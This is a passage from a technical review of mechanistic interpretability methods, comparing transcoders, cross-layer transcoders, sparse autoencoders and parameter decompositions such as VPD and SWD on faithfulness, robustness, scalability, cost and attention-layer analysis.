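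Gao and colleagues tested this on a four-layer dense model. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and used a bridge to translate the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, changing the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect on the dense model. Both tests show that the two models share a representation at one point, but not that they compute it with the same circuit.

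## Whether the parts found are the ones the model uses

Different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list. Similarly, a network trained to imitate part of a model can give the right outputs by a method the model doesn't use. An explanation is *mechanistically faithful* if it describes how the model computes its output, as well as predicting that output. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) thinks researchers introduced this problem almost without noticing in 2024, when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes what the activations contain, so a poor dictionary makes the computation hard to follow but doesn't misstate it. A transcoder is meant to describe the computation. If it uses a different method, it may agree with the model on ordinary text and go wrong on unusual inputs.

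### A lookup table that gives the right answers

The lookup table of Bushnaq and colleagues, with one made-up component for each training text, is an extreme case. A version for a single matrix fits in a few lines. Suppose the 2 × 2 identity matrix receives inputs x of length one that point in many directions. The piece x xᵀ returns x exactly, because

(x xᵀ)x = x(x · x) = x

The table has one such piece for each training input, and that piece counts as important only on that input. A remainder makes the full set of pieces sum to the identity matrix. Each input then needs only one piece, and the output is always correct.

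If the piece for (0.6, 0.8) stays in on the input (1, 0), it adds 0.6 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48), so the output is (1.36, 0.48) instead of (1, 0). VPD's random and adversarial masks leave supposedly unimportant pieces in at varying strengths, so this error would keep occurring during training. The split e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ avoids this error because e₂e₂ᵀ contributes nothing on (1, 0) at any strength, but (0.6, 0.8) then needs both pieces.

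The weaker test, which requires only that the important parts give the right output on their own, is easy to pass. Bushnaq and colleagues say that training for it directly would give almost perfect predictions without capturing any more of the model's computation.

They also show that the weaker test, which removes all the unimportant subcomponents, can be misleading for a single prediction. After the text "< u , v", their four-layer model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Deleting a group of attention subcomponents lowers this to 0.015. They then deleted the same group in their attribution graph. When an adversary chose how much of the unimportant subcomponents to leave in, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the true effect. When they removed all the unimportant subcomponents, it stayed at about 1.000, as if the deleted group did not matter. A graph of only 14 subcomponents, found by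 the weaker test, also predicts the bracket correctly but fails completely against an adversary.

### Transcoders that take shortcuts

A transcoder can memorise something the model never learned. The toy model in Olah's note computes the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two neurons per input:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random inputs finds these neurons. Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), until it made up 5% of the data, and the transcoder developed an extra feature that detects p and writes p:

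y = p · ReLU(λ p · x − b)

A sparsity penalty favors this feature because it replaces three. With λ = 1 and b = 2, the ReLU gives 3 − 2 = 1 on p, and the output is correct. But if the first input falls to 0.8, the model's first three outputs are (0.8, 1, 1), while the feature gives (0.8, 0.8, 0.8). More repetition and a stronger penalty both make such features more likely. Ordinary training text contains many repeated passages, so this could easily happen outside toy models.

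The mistake is visible in the *Jacobian*, the matrix that shows how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three coordinates, the model's Jacobian at p is the identity matrix, while the feature's is a matrix of ones. When Olah added a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians, the memorising feature disappeared, although some other features remained slightly inaccurate.

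Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) have another way to go wrong, because their features can write to several layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates it on a network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The inputs are +1 for true and −1 for false. The researchers set the weights by hand, so they know that the network works in two steps. Its first layer has four neurons:

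e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

One of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and both are 0 otherwise. The same goes for g and h with c and d. The second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The result is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features served as a lookup table. Four of these activated on the four inputs whose result is 1 and wrote the answer directly. A graph built from this CLT would show the inputs acting directly on the answer, but the real network cannot compute the answer if the link between its layers is cut. Transcoders trained separately for each layer found both steps.

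The researchers attribute this to the sparsity penalty. The penalty depends on the length of all the vectors a feature writes, joined into one, and this length grows slowly as the feature writes to more layers. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, while four separate features that each write one such vector have a total length of 4. An early feature that is already active can therefore replace later ones with only a small increase in its penalty.

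In GPT-2 small, the CLT had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way were about equally active in every layer. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence on the output came from CLT features in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the influence built up steadily across layers.

The two kinds of transcoder can also suggest different explanations of how the model processes the same text. The MIT software licence contains the phrase "sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma's per-layer transcoders have features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs, and these are active before "sell". They were also active at the expected places in 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists, and in none of 20 controls. Steering against them changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect in an invented licence.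 The researchers found no corresponding features in the CLT, whose graph suggests that the model memorised the licence.

The toy network proves that a CLT can skip a step, but it has only 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table is unusually small. The evidence from real models is indirect. Nobody knows the true circuit for the licence. The model may have memorised it, in which case the per-layer transcoders added a step. CLTs also don't always skip steps. The CLT graph for Dallas to Austin includes Texas as an intermediate step, which Lindsey and colleagues confirmed by intervening in the model itself. The practical risk is greatest when a CLT graph shows a short path, which could come from the model's own computation or from the penalty. This includes the shorter paths that Ameisen and colleagues counted among the advantages of CLTs.

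### Transcoder features and real units

Even when no circuit is known, researchers can compare a transcoder with the layer it imitates. Shabalin and Piotrowski, who found many copies of neurons in open transcoders, also measured the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP layer's. The similarity is 1 when the two matrices are proportional. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron copies alone scored about the same, while all the other features together scored only about 0.05. Results were similar in other layers.

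Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features that copy these neurons. Ablating those features' contributions reduced the model's accuracy on sums from 94.3% to 30.6%. Features less closely aligned with the neurons wrote to the same part of the activation space but had no strong effect.

These results count against the features that aren't copies, but the Jacobian test may underrate them. A layer's Jacobian is a sum over its neurons, so a feature that copies one neuron necessarily matches part of it. Olah points out that a feature spread over ten neurons should produce one large singular value in the Jacobian and nine small ones, which come from other things those neurons help to represent. A good transcoder would leave out the small ones, which would lower its similarity score. The test also measures only the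 effect of small changes, and features might do better or worse under full ablation.

Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the comparison to two open CLTs. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They consider this preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. The evidence is weak, because a feature that correctly combined the work of several layers would not resemble a single neuron either.

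Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, avoid the problem of unknown units by building a language model whose units are known. The model has five layers and writes simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active at each token contribute to the layer's output. The output is therefore a sum of eight known directions, which is the kind of sum that SAEs and transcoders are trained to find.

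This sparsity also makes the neurons easier to understand. A language model described each of 100 neurons based on texts that activate it, then used the description to guess whether the neuron would be active in other texts. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same prediction error and 50% for random guessing.

Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, giving each the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active entries. For each direction that a neuron writes, they then looked for the closest direction in the dictionary:

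| | Normalised reconstruction error | Average cosine similarity to the true directions |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.038 | 0.465 |
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |

The transcoder did better than the SAE on both measures, even though it has the harder task of predicting the layer's output, which the SAE receives as input. It also did better when the researchers changed the number of active entries to 4 or 16, or used other sparsity rules, so its lead does not depend on having the same form as the layer it imitates.

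This is good evidence that a dictionary benefits from information about the computation, but it also suggests that a transcoder recovers the computation only partly. The average cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. That is far better than chance (the closest of 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would have a cosine of about 0.24), but the directions were still well off the true ones, even though the transcoder reproduced the layer's output with an error of only 1%. In a production model, researchers don't know how many units to look for, and the units may not be neurons at all. Korznikov and colleagues did not include parameter decomposition in the comparison.

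### What VPD's subcomponents reproduce

VPD has no replacement layer that could learn a different method, but its causal importances can be wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues gave it 38,912 subcomponents for the 24 matrices of their model. About 10,000 of them were in use after training, and on average the model needed 205 at each token. To see how much of the model's ability the subcomponents capture, Bushnaq and colleagues measured the prediction error with different sets of them left in, always without the remainder Δ.

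They also converted each error into *pretraining compute recovered*, the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it had the same prediction error. Training improves a model quickly at first and slowly later, so a slightly higher error can match a point when the model had used only a small share of that compute.

| Subcomponents left in | Prediction error | Pretraining compute recovered |
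|---|---|---|
| (Original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Those with an importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| All, each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 82.4% figure shows only that the subcomponents nearly add up to the original weights. It doesn't test the importances, because nothing has been removed. The rows with a threshold are more useful to a reader of an explanation, because they show how well the model works with only the parts that supposedly matter. With only those parts, it performs about as well as a model that has had about a tenth of its training. Random masks do better, presumably because they keep part of many subcomponents that each contribute a little.

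Few other methods report this measure. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their results with those of a 16-million-feature SAE, which recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. They consider the comparison favourable because they decomposed every layer of their model, but they warn that it assumes both models used their training compute with similar efficiency. The models also differ enormously in size.

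The adversarial test is more worrying. For 128 texts of 512 tokens each, an optimiser searched for the most harmful masks that the importances allow, and had to use the same ones for every text. The KL divergence from the original predictions rose with the length of the search:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

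For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 vocabulary entries the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most ln 50,277 ≈ 10.8. After 160 steps, removing only "unimportant" subcomponents makes the predictions much worse than that. After 20 steps, the model still writes text that makes some sense. The adversarial loss has therefore made harmful masks harder to find than for SPD, but hasn't eliminated them.

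### VPD and transcoders on the same model

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained per-layer transcoders and CLTs on the four-layer model. They replaced all four MLP layers at once and compared how much the prediction error rose for a given number of active parts. The parts are hard to count fairly because a CLT feature writes to several layers and VPD uses two matrices for each MLP layer. The researchers tried three ways of counting, including the total number of active parameters, and the error rose least with VPD in all three.

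That advantage came from the training objectives. VPD was trained to match the model's final predictions, which is close to what the comparison measures, while the transcoders were trained to match each layer's activations. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave the methods matching objectives, VPD's advantage in sparsity and reconstruction disappeared. They report that VPD still held up better on objectives it wasn't trained on, whereas the transcoders overfitted to theirs. The argument for VPD therefore has to be that its parts describe the model better, not that it needs fewer of them for the same accuracy.

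The methods differ most clearly in feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents, from about 19,000 to 156,000. The number in use, meaning active at least once in a million tokens, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Sparsity and reconstruction also hardly changed. The transcoders used nearly all their features, whether the dictionary had about 4,000 or 32,000, and a further check confirmed that the larger ones had split features rather than found new ones.

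The lookup table explains the difference, because a VPD subcomponent made for a narrow group of inputs must also be harmless on all the others, even when a mask leaves it in. The stable count is strong evidence that VPD doesn't split features without limit. The count doesn't show that VPD has found the right 7,000 parts, since a method could settle on the same number of wrong parts each time.

The last comparison is about whether people can understand the parts. In an intruder test, where a language model picks the odd text out, VPD scored much better when Bushnaq and colleagues ignored importances below 0.1. It then did about as well as transcoders trained on each layer's activations, and better than transcoders trained on the final predictions. Ignoring small importances seems fair, because it raises the prediction error only from 2.94 to 2.95. Cao and colleagues got much lower scores when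 they ran VPD on single matrices of larger models.

An intruder test can't settle whether the parts are faithful to the model, because the model may not use a part that people recognise, and may well use parts that nobody can name. At least in a small model, though, the scores count against the suspicion that VPD achieves its robustness by finding parts that make no sense to people.

### How much robustness an explanation needs

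Researchers disagree about how seriously to take the failure after 160 steps. On a strict reading, it shows that the importances are wrong, because VPD defines an unimportant subcomponent as one that can be removed in any combination. Bushnaq and colleagues take it less seriously because an adversary can also exploit faint noise from circuits that the model hardly uses. Cao and colleagues go further and give up the ablation loss entirely to get parts that are easier to recognise.

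Bushnaq and colleagues accept that the circuits contributing the faint noise are somewhat involved in the output, so an explanation that omits them is only mostly faithful. But the explanation is much shorter and still predicts what happens in nearly all the cases anyone is likely to care about. They also think a decomposition could be substantially more robust than theirs.

Olah reaches a similar conclusion about transcoders. He would train them to match the model's Jacobian more closely, but not perfectly, because he expects part of the Jacobian to be a by-product of superposition. An explanation that reproduced the whole Jacobian would describe interference as mechanism. Both strategies therefore need a way to tell a weak mechanism from noise, which neither has yet.

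If the test is meant to show whether explanations of single texts can be combined, it should require only that the subcomponents needed for any two texts together give the right output on both. It need not require the same of an arbitrary selection that an optimiser has spent 320 steps tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that future searches could concentrate on sums of the subcomponents that other texts need. A decomposition that failed such a test would have a fault that matters for its main purpose. Their current test is broader, and they say it is still unclear whether the decomposition is robust enough for explanations to be combined.

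Part of the difficulty is that importance is a matter of degree, while VPD pushes it towards 0 or 1. Bushnaq and colleagues propose a function that would predict a cut-off for each subcomponent instead. Readers could then choose a short description with only the most important subcomponents, or a longer and more accurate one, but they would still have to decide how much error is acceptable.

### Whether there is one correct decomposition

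The search for the parts a model uses assumes there is a fact about what they are. One way to check is to train the same method twice from different random starting points, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did with transcoders of increasing size. The number of features with a close match in the other run rose from 9,800 in a dictionary of about 32,000 to only 22,000 in a dictionary of a million. By comparison, the layer has 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately. Most of the remaining features in the largest dictionary depend on the random start.

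The dictionary a transcoder learns can depend on where training starts. When training started from random directions, 11% of the features read a direction fairly similar to some neuron's (a cosine above 0.5). Shabalin and Piotrowski raised that share to 92% by starting from the neurons' own directions, and the transcoder reached the same loss sooner. Two very different dictionaries can therefore reproduce the layer equally well, so the loss is no reason to prefer either.

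Weights are ambiguous too. Olah notes that reordering the neurons of a layer, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, can leave a ReLU network's behaviour unchanged. Parameter decomposition avoids some of this, since a rank-one piece stays the same if one of its vectors doubles and the other halves:

(2u)(½v)ᵀ = u vᵀ

The weights alone still do not determine its choice of pieces. The ablation losses and the preference for few active pieces rule out many splits, but they can separate two mechanisms only if some tokens in the data need one without the other. If both are needed on every token, both always have an importance of 1 and no mask removes any part of either, so the ablation tests cannot determine where one ends and the other begins.

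Korznikov and colleagues show that two descriptions of one layer can both be useful. They trained an ordinary MLP layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate their sparse layer with 8,192. Each neuron in the smaller layer mixes many unrelated functions, and about 150 sparse neurons account for 80% of its activity. Its weights resemble a weighted average of the sparse neurons' weights, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.60, compared with about 0.15 when the pairing is shuffled. Describing the smaller layer in terms of the sparse neurons is only approximately accurate, but the result is much easier to read than the exact description in terms of the layer's own neurons.

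Bushnaq and colleagues remark that calling their components a network's true mechanisms requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy models. For most purposes, it would be enough to make the weaker claim that a decomposition is faithful if it correctly predicts the effects of ablations and edits. Several decompositions might meet this standard, and they could differ in detail or in how they group the parts. The lookup table and the CLT that skipped a layer would still fail it.

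Even if there were a single correct list of parts, it would not explain how they produce an output. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that their attribution graphs are not full computational graphs, and the gradients used to compute the edges can give wrong estimates of influence, as they did in APD. CLT graphs do let a reader follow the arithmetic from prompt to output, but this is the replacement model's arithmetic rather than the original model's.

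## Whether each approach can reach large models

A method can reach a large model by describing one part of it or all of it. OpenAI's sparse autoencoder with 16 million features describes a single layer of GPT-4, while VPD covers every attention and MLP matrix of a model with only four layers. Two other parameter-first projects fall between these extremes. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applies SPD, VPD's predecessor, to GPT-2 small. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits weight matrices into pieces whose entries are mostly zero.

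| Method | Model | Parameters | Share covered | Group | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | GPT-4 | Undisclosed | One layer | OpenAI | 2024 |
| SAEs (Gemma Scope) | Gemma 2 | Several sizes | Many layers | Google DeepMind | 2024 |
| CLT | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Undisclosed | All MLP layers | Anthropic | March 2025 |
| Transcoders | Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | All MLP layers | Neuronpedia (host) | August 2025 |
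| Transcoder | Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | One MLP matrix | IQuest Research and others | August 2026 |
| SPD | GPT-2 small | 124 million | Accounts differ; two sentences of text | Independent researchers | November 2025 |
| VPD | Four-layer model | 67 million | All 24 attention and MLP matrices | Goodfire and MATS | April 2026 |
| Sparse Weight Decomposition | GPT-2 small | 124 million | All 48 attention and MLP matrices | IQuest Research and others | August 2026 |
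| Sparse Weight Decomposition | Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | One MLP matrix | IQuest Research and others | August 2026 |
| ASPD | GPT-2 small | 124 million | All 72 attention and MLP matrices | University of Florida | September 2026 |
| ASPD | Qwen-3-8B | 8 billion | One attention matrix | University of Florida | September 2026 |

(GPT-2 small has 48 matrices in one row and 72 in another because it stores each layer's query, key and value matrices as one block, which Cao and colleagues split into three.)

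The activation-first strategy is well ahead on whole models, even though CLTs cover only the MLP layers. None of the parameter-first projects in the table covers all the matrices of a model larger than GPT-2 small. The two strategies are equally far along on single matrices, but that is a weak test of scale, because small errors add up when a method replaces every matrix.

### What a dictionary costs

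The computing resources a dictionary needs depend mainly on how many features it has. An SAE or transcoder feature takes two vectors to store, but a CLT feature needs another for each later layer, so it takes more vectors in a deeper model. In an 18-layer model with equally many features in every layer, the average CLT feature writes to 9.5 layers and consists of 10.5 vectors. In a 36-layer model with the same number of features per layer, the average rises to 19.5 vectors and the number of features doubles, so the CLT is 3.7 times as large.

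Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a CLT on Gemma 2 9B would take 3,800 H100 hours. That is about two and a half days on 64 chips, which a university group with a good grant could afford.

Training dictionaries also requires activations. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on 500 million tokens for their comparison with VPD. Storing one 768-dimensional vector per token takes 768 gigabytes at two bytes per number. A transcoder needs both the input and the output of its layer, so storing the activations for all four layers takes about six terabytes. Researchers who lack the space can generate activations during training and discard them after use. Either way, the language model only has to run forwards, because an ordinary SAE or transcoder learns from the error at its own layer. Different groups can also train dictionaries for different layers independently.

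### What adversarial parameter decomposition costs

VPD has to run the language model forwards and backwards several times per batch. Each training step needs one run of the original model, one with random masks and three with adversarial masks. Two of the adversarial runs are used only to make the masks more harmful. Training traces the error in the final prediction back through all the layers in each of the four masked runs.

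Bushnaq and colleagues repeated this step 400,000 times, each time on 64 texts of 512 tokens, for a total of 13.1 billion tokens. This was 26 times as much text as they used to train their transcoders, and a quarter of the 52.4 billion tokens they had used to train the language model.

The importance network is much larger than the subcomponents. The 38,912 subcomponents together take about 121 million numbers to store, a little over four times the 28 million weights they decompose. The importance network receives 27,648 activations per token and returns 38,912 importances. Including its input and output layers, it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model. It processed only a quarter as many tokens in training, but because of its size, training it still took roughly twice as much computation as training the language model, not counting the masked runs.

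The importance network could become a serious obstacle in larger models. Its output layer has one weight for each pairing of a subcomponent with one of the network's 2,048 internal dimensions, or about 80 million weights, more than the entire language model has. With ten times as many subcomponents and an importance network ten times as wide, the output layer would have 8 billion. Parameter decomposition doesn't require this design, and SPD worked with a tiny network for each subcomponent, although only in toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues call their architecture relatively simple for such a demanding task and expect better ones exist.

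The adversary also takes up memory. It keeps a separate number r for every subcomponent at every token position in the batch:

64 · 512 · 38,912 ≈ 1.28 billion numbers

Its optimiser stores two running averages for each of these, which brings the total to about 3.8 billion.

Finally, Bushnaq and colleagues list six settings that usually need adjusting for a new model. The importance penalty and the two learning rates typically need the most tuning. If the penalty is too strong, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the model badly, and if it is too weak, too many subcomponents stay active. Larger models will probably need a larger importance network, and deeper ones may need more adversarial steps per batch. To reduce the computation, Bushnaq and colleagues propose decomposing a model on a narrow selection of text, which would find only the subcomponents relevant to that text.

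### Is the method ready for larger models?

When the VPD researchers announced their method in May 2026, they called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". They are more cautious in their paper, where they describe 67 million parameters as still small and suggest that scaling further may take better adversaries and importance networks as well as better engineering.

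Two groups have since reported difficulties. Cao and colleagues found that the pieces VPD produced from single matrices in Gemma and Qwen were hardly more recognisable than chance. Yan and colleagues had trouble even with GPT-2 small. When they used VPD to replace one MLP output matrix in the eighth layer, the error in the model's predictions fell slowly and then levelled off. They compare circuits only between replacements whose prediction errors differ by at most 0.001, and VPD's error never came that close to those of the other methods. A modified version, trained to reproduce the matrix's output instead of the model's final predictions, did meet the threshold.

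Both reports are consistent with Cao and colleagues' explanation that the final prediction is too distant a signal for a single matrix. But both groups ran VPD on one matrix at a time, whereas its developers ran it on a whole model. VPD is also trained to find parts that survive ablation, so it will tend to do worse than methods trained purely for accuracy when accuracy is the entry requirement. Still, the reports are evidence against the idea that outsiders can already apply VPD to a larger model without much further work. In September 2026, Cao and colleagues still cited the four-layer model as the one on which VPD had been demonstrated, so the May claim remains a prediction.

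### GPT-2 small on two sentences

Christensen and Smith tried the cheap option of decomposing a model on very little text. They chose two sentences that GPT-2 small completes correctly, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. SPD found 96 active subcomponents, which they describe as a 99% reduction in size compared with the whole model. (Bushnaq and colleagues describe the work as covering a single layer, whereas Christensen and Smith write of several decomposed layers.)

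Three of the subcomponents were in the first MLP layer and active on only one of the athletes. Two responded to "obe" and "Bryant", the third to "Woods". To test them, Christensen and Smith edited the original model. For a subcomponent that reads v and writes u, with both vectors rescaled to length one, they replaced the matrix W with

W − (uᵀWv) u vᵀ

This removes whatever W itself carries from v to u, so the test does not depend on whether the decomposition copied the weights correctly. The probability of the right sport fell sharply, while the other sentence was largely unaffected. For Bryant, the full effect required suppressing a direction on both the first and last names. The edit for Woods removed only the link from athlete to sport. The edited model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. The edits were also checked on 100 synthetic facts to make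 sure they were not specific to a single sentence.

The edits are good evidence that these three directions matter, but the count of 96 is less reliable. An attention head with no active query or key subcomponents still attends equally to every token, and the count leaves out that computation. Christensen and Smith also noticed that with so little text, the decomposition could write new computations into subcomponents that the two sentences did not need, and might then find a smaller circuit than the one GPT-2 uses. To discourage this, they replaced only randomly selected layers in some training runs, so that the altered layers had to work alongside original ones.

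Another weakness is that a lookup table can satisfy part of their training loss, and a table for two sentences would need only two entries. SPD uses random masks, which discourage this solution, but it has no adversary. Several months before VPD, the experiment showed that parameter decomposition could find something useful in a pretrained language model, but the result doesn't show how the model handles other text.

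### Pieces with few connections

Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD) avoids nearly all the training. Yan and colleagues borrowed a network compression technique that approximates a matrix W as a sum of rank-one pieces u vᵀ. It allows only a fixed number of nonzero entries across all the vectors u and v, so each piece reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. The algorithm adjusts the u vectors while holding the v vectors fixed, then does the reverse, keeping only the largest entries each time. It tries to reproduce Wx on a small sample of activations x, so it doesn't need to backpropagate errors through the rest of the model.

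This method needs much less data. On the GPT-2 matrix that gave VPD trouble, SWD came close to the original model's predictions after a few thousand tokens, while the transcoder and the modified VPD needed about a million. Yan and colleagues then looked for circuits in four standard tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun. They removed pieces by fixing them at their average activation, and measured a circuit's size by its *active edges*, the nonzero entries in its pieces. At the same performance, SWD's circuits had fewer active edges than the other methods' circuits. The result also held for one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B.

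However, counting edges favours SWD from the start. The GPT-2 matrix has 768 · 3,072 ≈ 2.36 million entries, and in the main comparison SWD used half that many nonzero entries. That would average 1,536 edges per piece over 768 pieces, compared with 3,840 for a piece without zeros. SWD could therefore need twice as many pieces as a transcoder and still have the smaller circuit by this measure.

Replacing all 48 matrices of GPT-2 small was harder. The errors accumulated, and the prediction error came to 3.90. Yan and colleagues then trained the nonzero entries to predict the next token, which lowered it to 3.44. A sparse model they had trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights did about as well, at 3.45. SWD used 20.6 million tokens in total, while the sparse model used 2.9 billion. But the extra training rewarded good predictions, not agreement with GPT-2, so the improved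 replacement may no longer compute its answers the way GPT-2 does.

SWD also lacks much of what the parameter-first strategy was meant to provide. It has no importances, so every piece is in use on every token, and researchers have to pick out the relevant ones for each task. In one analysis, the 12 MLP output matrices had 9,208 pieces, or about 767 each. That is slightly fewer than the 768 dimensions each matrix writes to, and too few to separate mechanisms in superposition. The preference for zeros is also partly arbitrary. Rotating the residual stream would not change the model's behaviour, but it would change which pieces have few nonzero entries. Yan and colleagues warn that the pieces are not unique and can depend on the sample of activations, the starting point and the number of entries allowed.

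A variant of SWD uses no activations, so it takes little compute. With a quarter as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, it matched the weights more closely than the standard version, with a relative error of 0.366 instead of 0.415. But it made the model's predictions worse, because it used some of its entries on directions that rarely occur in real text.

### Naming the parts

Someone still has to work out what each subcomponent does. For the four-layer model, Bushnaq and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model from Google. For each subcomponent, they gave Gemini up to 30 passages of at most 41 tokens in which the subcomponent's importance exceeded 0.1, along with lists of the tokens most associated with it, both in the text and in the four-layer model's predictions. Gemini returned a label of about eight words and a short explanation. They labelled the 10,000 most frequently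 active subcomponents this way, practically all of those in use.

The passages for all 10,000 come to about 12 million tokens, which a language model can read at modest cost. The same procedure would take about 37 billion tokens for the 30 million features of Haiku's largest CLT. A large laboratory could have a language model read that much text, though it would be expensive, but no team of people could read it all.

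Automated labels contain mistakes, some of which are hard to notice. Two query subcomponents in the second attention layer are active mainly on the tokens just after the start of a text, and Bushnaq and colleagues report that the labels seem to leave this out. People make similar errors when they work from example passages, as Anthropic's researchers did with the "_6 + _9" feature. A language model can test labels by using them to predict where a part will be active. Such predictions were far more accurate for the sparse model of Korznikov and colleagues than for an ordinary model, so automation works much better when the parts already have a clear meaning.

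Even a correct label describes only when a part is active or what it tends to promote. To explain a prediction, researchers have to find out how the parts affect one another, and automation has helped less with this. Anthropic's researchers still group features by hand, and Bushnaq and colleagues traced circuits manually for a few prompts, in a model with fewer than 10,000 active parts. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to automate the tracing too, since a full account of even their small model would require much more of it.

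## Whether attention layers can be decomposed

The cross-layer transcoders trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku imitate all of its MLP layers but none of its attention layers. VPD and ASPD split the matrices of an attention layer the same way they split any other matrix. Splitting them explains little by itself, because someone still has to work out how the pieces of four matrices together determine where a head attends and what information it moves.

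### Why attention is hard for activation methods

Up to a fixed scaling factor, a head's score for attending from position i to position j is

sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

The attention score is a product of two tokens' activations, so a feature at position j may raise it a lot or not at all, depending on what is active at position i. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this problem in their attribution graphs by freezing the attention patterns, which leaves the scores unexplained.

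In the Aunt Sally example, which Haiku also completes with "Sally", people want to explain the attention scores. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the original graph has a strong direct edge from the first "Sally" to the output. This edge shows that the model copied the name, which was already clear, but not how the attention heads found it.

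The softmax adds a further complication. If two tokens have scores of 3 and 1, the first gets e³/(e³ + e¹) ≈ 88% of the attention. Adding a third token with a score of 4 reduces the first token's share to 26%, although its own score hasn't changed. A full explanation of why a head attends to one token therefore also has to cover the other tokens' scores.

A single behaviour may also be spread over several heads, which researchers call *attention superposition*. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for it with *multitoken transcoders*, whose features read a direction at one token and write a direction at another. Each feature connects tokens through a learned mixture of the layer's existing attention patterns. When the researchers restricted each feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the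 same error, and its features more often connected seemingly unrelated tokens.

Attention features may also span several layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one SAE on the value vectors of two layers together. For a similar error, it needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs. Both results are preliminary and indirect, since nobody knows the model's true attention features. But they make it unlikely that labelling heads one by one will be enough.

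### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues explain attention scores with the features of an SAE trained on the residual stream. With feature directions f and strengths a, an activation is

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + offset + error

Substituting this for both xᵢ and xⱼ and multiplying out gives one term for each pair of features:

sᵢⱼ = Σ aₘ(i) · aₙ(j) · (fₘᵀ W_QK fₙ) + terms with an offset or an error

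The sum covers every pair of a feature m active at position i and a feature n active at position j. For example, if their strengths are 2 and 3 and the factor in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The terms add up exactly to the score, and researchers can list them by size to see which pairs matter. Kamath and colleagues call these terms *QK attributions*.

They also need to know which heads to examine. For an edge from a source feature s to a target feature t, they compute each head's share, or *head loading*:

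a_s · a_t · (f_tᵀ W_O W_V f_s) · A

Here A is the fraction of attention that the head gives to the source's position. This would have been impractical in the original graphs, because an edge could cross many layers. With six heads per layer, information can pass through each layer in seven ways, through one of the heads or past them all, so there are 7¹⁰ ≈ 282 million routes through ten layers. Kamath and colleagues put an SAE after every layer, which limits each edge to a single layer. But this method loses the linear paths through MLP layers that transcoders provide, so the edges may hold only for the prompt under study.

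In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads responded both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where the selected heads computed their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested typical names for aunts instead. This required intervening on roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough, probably because later heads otherwise compensate for the loss.

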